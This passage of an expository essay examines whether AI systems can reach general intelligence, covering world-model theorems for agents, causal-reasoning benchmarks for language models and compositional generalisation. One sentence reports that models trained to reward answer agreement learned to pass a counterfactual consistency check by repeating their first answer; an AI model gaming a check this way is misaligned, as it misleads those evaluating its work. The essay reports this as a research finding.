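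The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals, n, is the depth of the goal. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair works with the chance of finding an engineer.

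The agent can be imperfect. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so if the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this one must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem requires the agent to meet this bound for all goals up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" remains loosely defined, and researchers apply it to anything from a learned simulator to a system that generates future observations and actions together. Here it has the precise meaning used by Richens and colleagues, which is an estimate of every transition probability P, with a limit on the error, so knowing only the present state of the world does not count.

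The observer extracts these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot is pushing a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push. The observer tells the robot either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times in ten. The robot cannot affect whether a push opens the door, so it should choose the option with the more likely outcome, and the arm it raises shows which outcome it predicts.

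| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

As the observer raises k, a perfect robot switches arms at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because switching earlier or later would exceed its allowed error. A robot with δ = 0.5 is allowed more error and could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

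More pushes give a finer estimate. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for making the attempt and one for the result, and the opening signal adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.053 at n = 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs to reach only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so for goals of depth 1,801, it still reveals P to within 0.053. Even limited success at long goals therefore requires accurate knowledge, except of rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the permitted error is about 0.003, or three times the probability itself, so an agent can be highly capable and still be badly wrong about how likely some unusual outcomes are.

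Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth in the test | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
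| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than 50 helped very little, presumably because the agents' own knowledge had become the limit. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ, yet the procedure still worked well on average. The researchers had designed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the test shows that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, but it is no evidence that model-free training produces one.

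Brooks was right about agents concerned only with the very next state. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. It needs to know only which action is best for each immediate goal. If all the actions work equally well, any choice is perfect, whether they succeed 1% of the time or 99%. A world model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps.

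### Why new environments demand more than new goals

The two theorems require different amounts of causal knowledge. For example, a robot might work in a greenhouse where each state records whether the air is humid and whether the windows are misted. The transition probabilities include how often humid air and misted windows occur together after the robot opens a vent or waters the plants. The robot can use these probabilities to plan for any goal in the greenhouse without knowing whether the humidity causes the mist or the other way around.

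Now suppose a visitor fits heated windows that never mist over. Whether the air will still be humid depends on whether humidity causes the mist or the mist causes humidity, and the old transition probabilities are usually consistent with both. The robot needs to know the direction of causation to cope with this change, but did not need to know it for new goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, and suggest that agents' abilities may form a hierarchy like Pearl's.

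The greenhouse robot still has some causal knowledge, because its transition probabilities describe what happens when it acts. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, places this knowledge at Pearl's second level, intervention, provided that choosing an action counts as intervening. He also proved that it does not generally extend to the third level, counterfactuals. Even when an agent performs perfectly on these goals, its choices do not determine what would have happened had it acted differently on a particular occasion. Success at such goals therefore does not support the claim that general intelligence needs counterfactuals.

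### Agents that guess, forget or specialise

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that chooses partly at random can sometimes pick one half of an either-or goal and sometimes the other, so the observer looks for the point where the agent switches from favouring one half to favouring the other. This works if δ is below one half. At one half, the agent could meet the requirement by tossing a coin every time, and the observer would learn nothing. Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough for agents that do not randomise, such as "succeed r times in a row, or fail s times in a row". With these goals, the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

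Cifuentes's result on hidden states holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, which then seems to have a model of a world it cannot observe. This is possible because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent needs the probability only for its opening bet. After that, moving at random is a perfect strategy for these goals, and the agent can achieve one without being able to detect that it has. He notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be perfect without a model of the hidden probabilities.

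Nayebi deals with hidden states by asking the agent to bet on future observations. If an outcome has a probability of 75%, betting against it wins only 25% of the time. That is two-thirds less often than the best bet, and this fractional shortfall is the agent's regret. An agent whose regret on such bets averages 0.1 can therefore bet the wrong way at most 15% of the time. Unlike the earlier theorems, this result requires good performance only on average over the tasks, which researchers can measure.

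The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two boxes look identical, but the agent earlier saw someone put a ball in one and leave the other empty. If its memory is the same when it faces either box, it must bet the same way on both, and it will do badly on one of them. An agent that does well on average on bets like these must therefore have a memory that differs between the two boxes. Nayebi calls results of this type selection theorems, because the tasks select for certain internal structure. They cannot show that an agent must represent a distinction that the tasks never test.

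Agents may also be good at some things and poor at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent that chooses actions by the current state alone cannot keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get longer. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best at each of 500 sub-goals has less than 1% of the best overall success rate. Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time. For example, an agent that books tickets online may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, and can be completely wrong about pages it never needs. If it performs well on goals that isolate the login step, it must have an accurate estimate for that step. But their procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

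Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered the least general case, an agent with one goal. Their agents collect as much of a single reward as possible, choosing each action by the current state. They proved that if all environments were equally likely beforehand, a perfect agent's choices carry exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n now stands for the number of states and m for the number of actions. There are mⁿ ways to assign an action to every state, and each is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

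In an environment the size of the 2025 test, with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description would need 1,900 separate probabilities. Listing the agent's 20 chosen actions, one for each state, takes the same 46 bits, and few people would call such a list a world model. Specialists can therefore do without a world model in any ordinary sense, and the case for premise 1 rests on breadth and long-term planning.

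### What the theorems give each side

The theorems support premise 1 as far as world models are concerned, but they do not show that an agent must think in terms of objects or space. The 2025 theorem treats each state of the world as a single item with no parts. In practice a more compact description seems unavoidable, since twenty objects that can each be in ten places already make 10²⁰ states. Objects and places are obvious candidates for the terms of that description, but this argument is not part of the theorems. The theorems also leave open whether designers should build any of this knowledge in, as Marcus proposes, because they apply to an agent however it acquired its abilities.

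This last feature makes the theorems a problem for critics of current methods. If every sufficiently general agent has a world model, then a system that became that general through text prediction and trial and error would have one too. A critic who grants that a system performs well across enough long tasks cannot deny that it has a world model because of how it was trained, or because it "merely predicts the next word". The critic has to show that the system performs badly, so premise 2 becomes a question about performance.

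Defenders of current methods cannot simply cite the theorems as support either. The result on immediate goals shows that success at many short tasks implies little about whether an agent has a world model. A high average score on a benchmark also does not establish that an agent has a model of conditions the benchmark leaves out. No one has shown that a leading language model satisfies the assumptions of either DeepMind theorem. The world such a model deals with is neither finite nor unchanging, and the model observes only part of it. People do not satisfy the assumptions either, since nobody stays within a fixed margin of perfection on every goal of depth 200. The theorems therefore concern an idealised agent, and they apply to human-level intelligence only to the extent that it resembles one. Nayebi's version comes closest to being testable, because it uses average performance and allows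 for hidden states.

Having a model is also different from using one. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent consults it when planning. In principle, a vast table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. Such a table is impractical because the number of possible goals grows explosively with their depth, so a real agent would need some way to work out its actions. The theorems cover only the agent's choices, so finding out how it works them out requires studying the inside of the system.

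They also leave open how hard a world model is to learn. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Where the world is too complicated or unpredictable to model in advance, an agent cannot be sure of succeeding at long tasks and has to learn as it goes, no faster than the world responds. This limits machines, but it applies equally to people and to systems with built-in concepts. To establish a ceiling for one method, a critic would have to show that it cannot learn world models that other learners can.

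## How well do language models answer causal questions?

Premise 2 is that current systems lack causal and relational reasoning. Early tests of causal reasoning in language models gave conflicting results. In 2023, GPT-4 did well when Kıcıman and colleagues gave it pairs of variables and asked which one influences the other. In the same year, models did badly on two benchmarks of formal causal questions, Corr2Cause and CLadder. Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. CLadder has 10,112 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Vamosi (2025) reports in *CRAwDAD* that GPT-4, when told to work step by step, got 70% of the CLadder questions right and 62% of the counterfactual ones, compared with about 50% for guessing.

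The earlier question about altitude and temperature is of the first kind, and a model can answer it from memory. CLadder questions are different. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how a program creates them by starting from a causal graph with probabilities attached, calculating the answer, and turning the problem into English with a template. Some versions use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". The first hospital's table could be rewritten this way, with "zory" in place of the drug, "gwet" in place of recovery and a third invented word for severity. The model couldn't recall from any text whether zory increases gwet. It would have to notice that the third variable influences both, and weight the groups accordingly.

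The altitude question therefore measures remembered causal facts. The zory question measures inference, as long as nothing else in it gives the answer away.

Counterfactual questions can be easy. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that GPT models did well on counterfactuals in the study by Kıcıman and colleagues. But those questions typically stated one event and asked what would have happened without it.

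### High scores on formal questions

Scores on CLadder have since risen close to the maximum. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used CLadder's generator to make 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 94.7% correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.5%. The gap between Pearl's levels has also narrowed. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 scored 83% on association and 67.5% on intervention, even with prompts that led it through the causal steps. GPT-5.5 scored at least 88% on every type of intervention and counterfactual question.

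Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because the generator leaves patterns in the questions. One type of question describes, for example, a college where talent and hard work both help applicants get in. Among the admitted students, talent and hard work are negatively correlated, since an applicant who had less of one usually needed more of the other. The question is whether talent affects hard work, and the answer is no. But the answer to every question of this type depends only on the wording, and is "no" if the question is whether one thing affects the other and "yes" if the question is whether it does not.

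To test how far such patterns go, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, using only surface features such as question length, a few of the probabilities and the presence of certain words. It got 87% right. They also trained four open models on 16,000 public CLadder questions with their yes-or-no answers. All four improved, from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. CLadder has been public since 2023, so the leading models may have learned the same patterns.

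Next, the researchers deleted parts of the questions. Five leading models lost at most 4.2 points without the background and the causal graph. When some or all of the probabilities were missing, nobody could calculate the answers, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

The result without the graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining probabilities are often the ones the correct formula needs, and a person might guess the graph from them. The two-hospital test described earlier, which keeps the same numbers but changes the causal graph, would be a better test. The scores without probabilities are harder to dismiss, although everyday knowledge would help with a question about coffee and exam results.

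The scores for separate types of question allow a further check on the explanation that the models learned surface patterns.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 97% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Two causes of one effect (talent and hard work) | 100% | 57% | 95% | 70% |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 49% | 70% | 94% | 93% |
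| All types | 87% | 81% | 95% | 94% |

"With reasoning" means that the model produces intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of the talent questions wrong, although one rule about wording solves all of them. If it had learned CLadder's patterns, these should have been its easiest questions. On the counterfactuals in the third row, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both GPT models got more than 90% right. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score on these from 70% to 94%, which makes sense if it was working the answers out. These results don't settle the matter, because the models may know patterns that the random forest's features left out. But they do count against Clarke and colleagues' view that superficial patterns are the most likely explanation.

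Language models' performance can be very fragile when they answer without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues deleted single fragments of words from questions put to GPT-5.2. In one case, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%. On an almost identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time even before any deletion.

On CounterBench, a benchmark of formal counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, every GPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48% and 53%, with or without reasoning. Chance is 50%. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that CounterBench's creators also found near-random scores.

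This result needs repeating with other prompts before anyone relies on it. If it holds, success on CLadder does not carry over even to a closely related test. But the models' scores are oddly similar, given that the same models differ by almost 40 points on CLadder. The random forest trained on CLadder also got 79% on CounterBench, so those questions must contain surface patterns of their own. Clarke and colleagues used what they call a one-word prompt, and a fault in the set-up could also produce such similar scores.

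### When intuition competes with the premises

A model can also fail by answering from facts learned in training instead of the assumptions in the question. CLadder tests for this with questions that replace one variable with something unrelated, giving claims such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits", and with questions that use invented words. GPT-5.5 scored 95% on the first kind and 94% on the second, about the same as on ordinary questions, so it does not seem to have relied on those facts.

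Other studies have found that wording does affect the answers. Clarke and colleagues report that *Ice cream doesn't cause drowning* (Du and colleagues, 2025), which predates the current models, found that models' conclusions changed with the labels given to the variables. *CausalFlip* (2026) is another benchmark designed to separate causal judgment from matching meanings. *Vernier* (2026) found that two small Qwen models used word cues in place of causal structure most on intervention and counterfactual questions, while a third small model, Phi-3, showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which GPT models tended to report causes where there were none. One possible reason is that people write "this led to that" far more often than they write that two events were unrelated.

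Keeping to a premise is harder in a long answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. Six leading models answered in free text. Five were released in the first half of 2026 and the sixth, Qwen3-Max, in 2025.

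Because such questions have no single right answer, the researchers scored the explanations. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into causal links and checked whether the text supported every link. It also graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of these two scores.

| Model | Final score (out of 100) |
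|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 |

Among answers that scored below 60, every model's most common fault was a missing or unsupported step between one event and the next. Drifting away from the premise was less common, occurring in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of those from the other models.

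These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The judge's final scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.83), but the judge credits only what an answer states, so a writer who leaves out an obvious step loses points. It is also unclear what score a good historian or engineer would get. The ranking of models and the types of fault are more informative than how far the scores fall below 100.

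### Wrong facts about populations

Faulty information can make a causal answer wrong even when the inference is sound. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know how common things are in the United States, using 169 tasks drawn from ten large surveys and official datasets. In one example, a user asks how likely a 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a body mass index of 29 is to have diabetes. A score of 100 means that a model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the real figures, and 0 means that they are no better than a crude guess.

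When asked to state probabilities, the best models averaged 41 on questions with one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions with several. The researchers calculated that always answering with the national average would score 46 on a subset of the harder tasks, where no model clearly did better. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where the researchers tried it. Most of the models were small and open. The strongest were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, although GPT-5 was already available, so little can be concluded about the best models, even those of November 2025.

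Plečko and colleagues connect these scores to the causal hierarchy. Calculating a drug's effect from hospital records requires both correct causal assumptions and correct frequencies. They conclude that a model with the wrong frequencies is not guaranteed to answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals correctly.

This is true of a model that calculates effects from frequencies it remembers, but not of one that has read the result of a randomised trial or receives the frequencies in its prompt. Most doctors would also have to look up the diabetes rate for that woman. Wrong facts make a model's advice less reliable, but they are poor evidence that it cannot reason about causes.

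### Designing a study

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies all the information its questions require. CLadder therefore cannot show whether a model can judge if the available evidence supports a causal conclusion. Such judgments are a large part of the work in medicine or economics.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can design a study to measure a policy's effect. It uses 744 published studies of real policies, such as tax reforms and student loans. The model receives a description of a policy and its setting, then must choose a method, define the groups to compare, identify what to control for and list its assumptions. The main results come from 74 studies published in 2025, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

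GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 12 models, with 0.578 out of 1. The others included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so the test covered leading models of late 2025 but none from 2026. GPT-5.1 chose the right kind of method only 49% of the time. In 42 of the 74 studies, the method was difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. Always choosing it would have matched the published method in 57% of cases, more often than any of the models did working alone.

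Dividing the work among several copies of a model, with separate roles for theory, method, trial data and criticism, raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665. The benchmark treats the published design as correct, although economists often disagree about which design suits a policy, so a model may lose some points for choosing a reasonable alternative.

### Choosing experiments

A harder test gives a model an unknown system and lets it decide what to try. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did this in October 2026 with 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In ACED-Repair, one part of the test, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. It can measure the system as it runs, or set any of about 25 controls to new values and see what happens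 to 400 fresh units.

The names and units are realistic, but the designers assign each control's causal role at random, so knowing about greenhouses does not reveal which control matters. To pass, the model must find a fix that achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the designers' search found, and give a largely correct account of the cause.

GPT-6 Astra passed both parts in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. The models fixed more systems than they could explain, as the next table shows for some of the nine types of system. The figures for Opus come from 540 systems, and those for the GPT models from three runs on 54.

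| Type of system | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| The best dose lies between too little and too much | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |
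| All nine types | 36% | 53% | 44% |

Because the simulator could grade every experiment, the researchers could see where each investigation failed. Most open models tested a relevant control on its own in fewer than half of the systems. Opus did so in 59%, but it tried all the relevant controls in the helpful direction in only 44%, often because the correlations in the original data suggested the opposite direction. The GPT-6 models passed this stage about 90% of the time. They then tended to miss the right dose or a second control, and they tried a fix that worked in only about half of their investigations. Models that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it.

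Some of these failures have little to do with causal reasoning. In the standard test, a model sees only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, though it can also run code on the stored data. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history of its investigation, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Allowing Opus twice as many experiments raised its pass rate by 13 percentage points. Luck also affected the results a good deal. GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate on the same systems was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs.

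A short script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them, within the same limit of 15 experiments, fixed about 51% of the systems, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra. Unlike the models, the script kept all its data in memory. It could not explain the causes well, and it failed on systems that had two separate causes or needed different treatment for different groups. Still, a model that had mastered causal investigation should easily beat such a simple procedure.

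Models did much better when they were given the question. In ACED-Query, the second part of the benchmark, models could still request observations and experiments, but the question named the effect to look for. On the basic questions, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% with at least one version of the surrounding software. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on the harder questions, but it almost never repaired a system. The GPT-6 models led on repair but did poorly in some versions of ACED-Query, where they had only four turns. The two tasks evidently require partly different skills.

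### What raises the scores

It is hard to train models on counterfactual questions, because nobody can observe what would have happened. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) avoids this problem by writing causal systems as computer programs. A computer can then find the correct answers to any number of counterfactual questions, using the same steps as in the earlier example of y = 2x + u.

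A language model built the programs by adding one variable at a time, up to ten, each with a meaningless four-letter name. The researchers then had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, attempt the questions, and trained it on its own correct solutions, starting with two variables and working up to eight. The table shows the share of correct answers on new programs. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable in the system.

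| Model | Invented names | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 15% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 45% | 61% |

Training brought a very small model close to GPT-5.5 on causal questions that used invented names. Much less of the gain carried over to questions that used medical terms, which the model had not practised on. Without special training, the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-4B did better than the trained model on these medical questions. The trained model also improved on causal problems from outside sources, including standard medical networks and school arithmetic.

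Code seems to be a good way to teach models causal reasoning. A model trained on programs did better on medical questions in ordinary English than one trained on English descriptions, and training on both worked best. Astorga and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prompts written as code improved models' causal answers. The training programs need not come from a stronger model, since Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5.

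Lin and colleagues check a model's counterfactual answers without needing to know the correct ones. For example, the model calculates that six apples at $2 each cost $12, then calculates what they would have cost at $3 each, then changes the price back to $2 and calculates the total again. If the first and third answers differ, the model has made a mistake somewhere, so the software discards the attempt and asks again. It took about four attempts on average.

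The researchers tested the check only on small open models. It improved most models' answers to arithmetic problems with an added condition, but made little difference on the standard versions. On altered programming questions, it helped Llama models and harmed others. A model can also pass the check by repeating its first answer. When the researchers rewarded agreement during training, they had to stop early to keep models from learning to do this.

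Criticism from another model can help too. Vamosi had two open models of 32 billion parameters answer CLadder questions and argue when they disagreed. On counterfactuals, debate raised the DeepSeek model's score from 68% to 80% and the Qwen model's from 72% to 80%. Both models were well behind the leading systems of the time.

None of these methods has clearly produced a skill that works on any causal structure. Astorga and colleagues tested on new systems, but most came from the same generator as the training examples. They say their results do not guarantee that a model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere. Clarke and colleagues' open models scored about 50% on CounterBench before training on CLadder, and between 59% and 72% afterwards. This may not be a general gain in causal reasoning, because the random forest reached 79% in the same way.

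### What the scores say about premise 2

Premise 2 is very hard to defend if it means that current systems cannot reason about causes at all. The strongest evidence against it is ACED-Repair, because the causal roles in each system are random and no training text could contain them. Models had to discover the roles by experiment, and the best models often succeeded, even where the correlations were misleading. CLadder is also evidence against the premise, but it is less clear how the models reach their answers on it.

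A weaker version of the premise is that models lack causal reasoning of the breadth and reliability that general intelligence requires. The failures on ACED-Repair and the gaps in long counterfactual explanations support this version. How strongly they support it depends on how well people do on the same tasks, and the main results for ACED, InterveneBench and *The Illusion of What If* do not include human scores. Few people would find two hidden causes among 25 controls in 15 experiments, and failing a test that most people would also fail cannot show that a model falls short of human generality.

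The models may also be failing at something other than causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that further controlled experiments would be needed to separate failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistical inference or search. For example, GPT-6 Astra can often find and fix one cause but almost never fixes two in the same system. It may have trouble with causes, or with combining steps that it can already do separately.

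## Can models combine familiar parts in new ways?

Difficulty fixing two causes at once fits an old complaint about neural networks, that they learn parts but cannot freely recombine them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic version of this complaint in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* in 1988. The ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts is called compositional generalisation.

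Anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but real speakers know both because they build sentences out of words and phrases. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that thought has it too. They reasoned that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think the reverse, so the two thoughts must be made of the same parts.

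A neural network need not have this property. Suppose one unit in a network stands for "John as the one who loves" and another for "the girl as the one who is loved". Nothing connects these units to the ones for the reversed roles, so the network could represent that John loves the girl but be unable to represent that the girl loves John. The same problem affects all relational reasoning, since "above", "before" and "inside" each have two roles to fill. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it would be very strange to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

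Their argument concerns what a network's design guarantees. They accepted that a network can implement a symbol-using system, and thought this was the only sensible way to understand networks as an account of the mind. If training produced a systematic network, they could say that it had become a symbol system. This reply would save their theory of the mind, but it would not help the case for a ceiling, which depends on whether training can produce such a network.

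### From SCAN to many small grammars

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this on neural networks in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 short commands paired with the actions they call for. "Jump twice", for example, means JUMP JUMP. When they chose the training commands at random, the networks got over 99% of the remaining commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" only as a single-word command, but on many combinations of other words, such as "walk twice" and "run and look left". The best networks got about 1% of the new commands containing "jump" right. Networks trained on short action sequences also did badly on longer ones.

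Some researchers responded by building relations into the network's layout, as in relation networks. Lake and Baroni instead changed the training. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, they trained a standard transformer on many small tasks, each with its own made-up grammar, so it had to work out what new words meant from a few examples each time. In one grammar, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. On new grammars, people and the network both gave the systematic answer about 80% of the time and made similar mistakes. The mistakes were similar partly by design, because the researchers had mixed human-like errors into the training data.

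The new training also solved the "jump" problem almost completely. A network with no built-in rules can therefore become systematic if its training rewards it for doing so, which is strong evidence against a ceiling on systematicity. But the network failed completely when the correct answer was longer than any it had practised, and most later disputes have been about length.

### Multiplication and remembered sub-steps

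Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied longer problems in *Faith and Fate* (2023). One task was multiplication, which breaks down into known steps: multiplying two digits, carrying and adding. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems right and almost none of the four-digit by four-digit ones. The team also trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones.

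Dziri and colleagues then looked for the sub-steps of each test problem in the training data. Multiplying 35 by 47, for example, involves 35 × 7 = 245 and 35 × 4 = 140. Chains of sub-steps like these had usually appeared in training far more often for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model was matching remembered fragments of calculations instead of following a general procedure.

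This is good evidence about GPT-3, but it does not show that a model that remembers fragments can't also be following a procedure. People recall 7 × 8 from memory while doing long multiplication, and they make fewer mistakes on the facts they have practised most. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) reports that such experiments led to the suggestion that language models lack the expressive power to compute functions built from simpler ones. This claim is about what a network could do with any possible training, and it can be tested with theorems.

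### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from the others and updates its own. A longer input adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps the network can take before producing the next word stays the same.

Suppose five cups are rearranged according to a long list of instructions, and the problem is to find where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to follow the instructions in order, taking one step for each. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain type of shallow circuit can. Complexity theorists widely assume that such circuits cannot solve the cup problem for lists of every length. If they are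 right, no transformer of this kind can do so in a single pass either.

The theorem is about lists of instructions of unlimited length, so a network could still handle long lists in practice. It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take only ten such rounds, and a network with dozens of layers has enough layers for that. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single layer cannot reliably find a person's grandparent, which means applying "parent of" twice, if the family tree is large enough. That proof needs no unproved assumptions, but their results for deeper networks rely on standard conjectures.

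Chain of thought changes this, because the network runs through all its layers again for each word it writes, using the earlier words as input. In the cup problem, it can write down the new arrangement after every instruction, so it can do more steps in sequence by writing more. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, including multiplication. The network's limited depth therefore puts no ceiling on a model that can write as much as it needs.

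None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem needs exponential time, or its strong version. OpenAI refuted both in October 2026. Some theorems about transformers did assume the strong version, including those of Alman and Song (2023) and of Keles and colleagues (2023). Under that assumption, the time needed to compute attention, the operation that gathers information from other positions, must in general grow roughly with the square of the text's length. Those theorems now rest on a false assumption, but they dealt with speed and not with what a transformer can compute.

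The positive theorems show that some setting of the network's connections solves the problem, but not that training will find that setting or that the network will follow the procedure without errors.

### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025, developers had trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether these models could carry out long procedures. They used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules.

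| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 |
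| Blocks world | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, versions that answered without a long chain of thought did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds solved almost none of the large ones.

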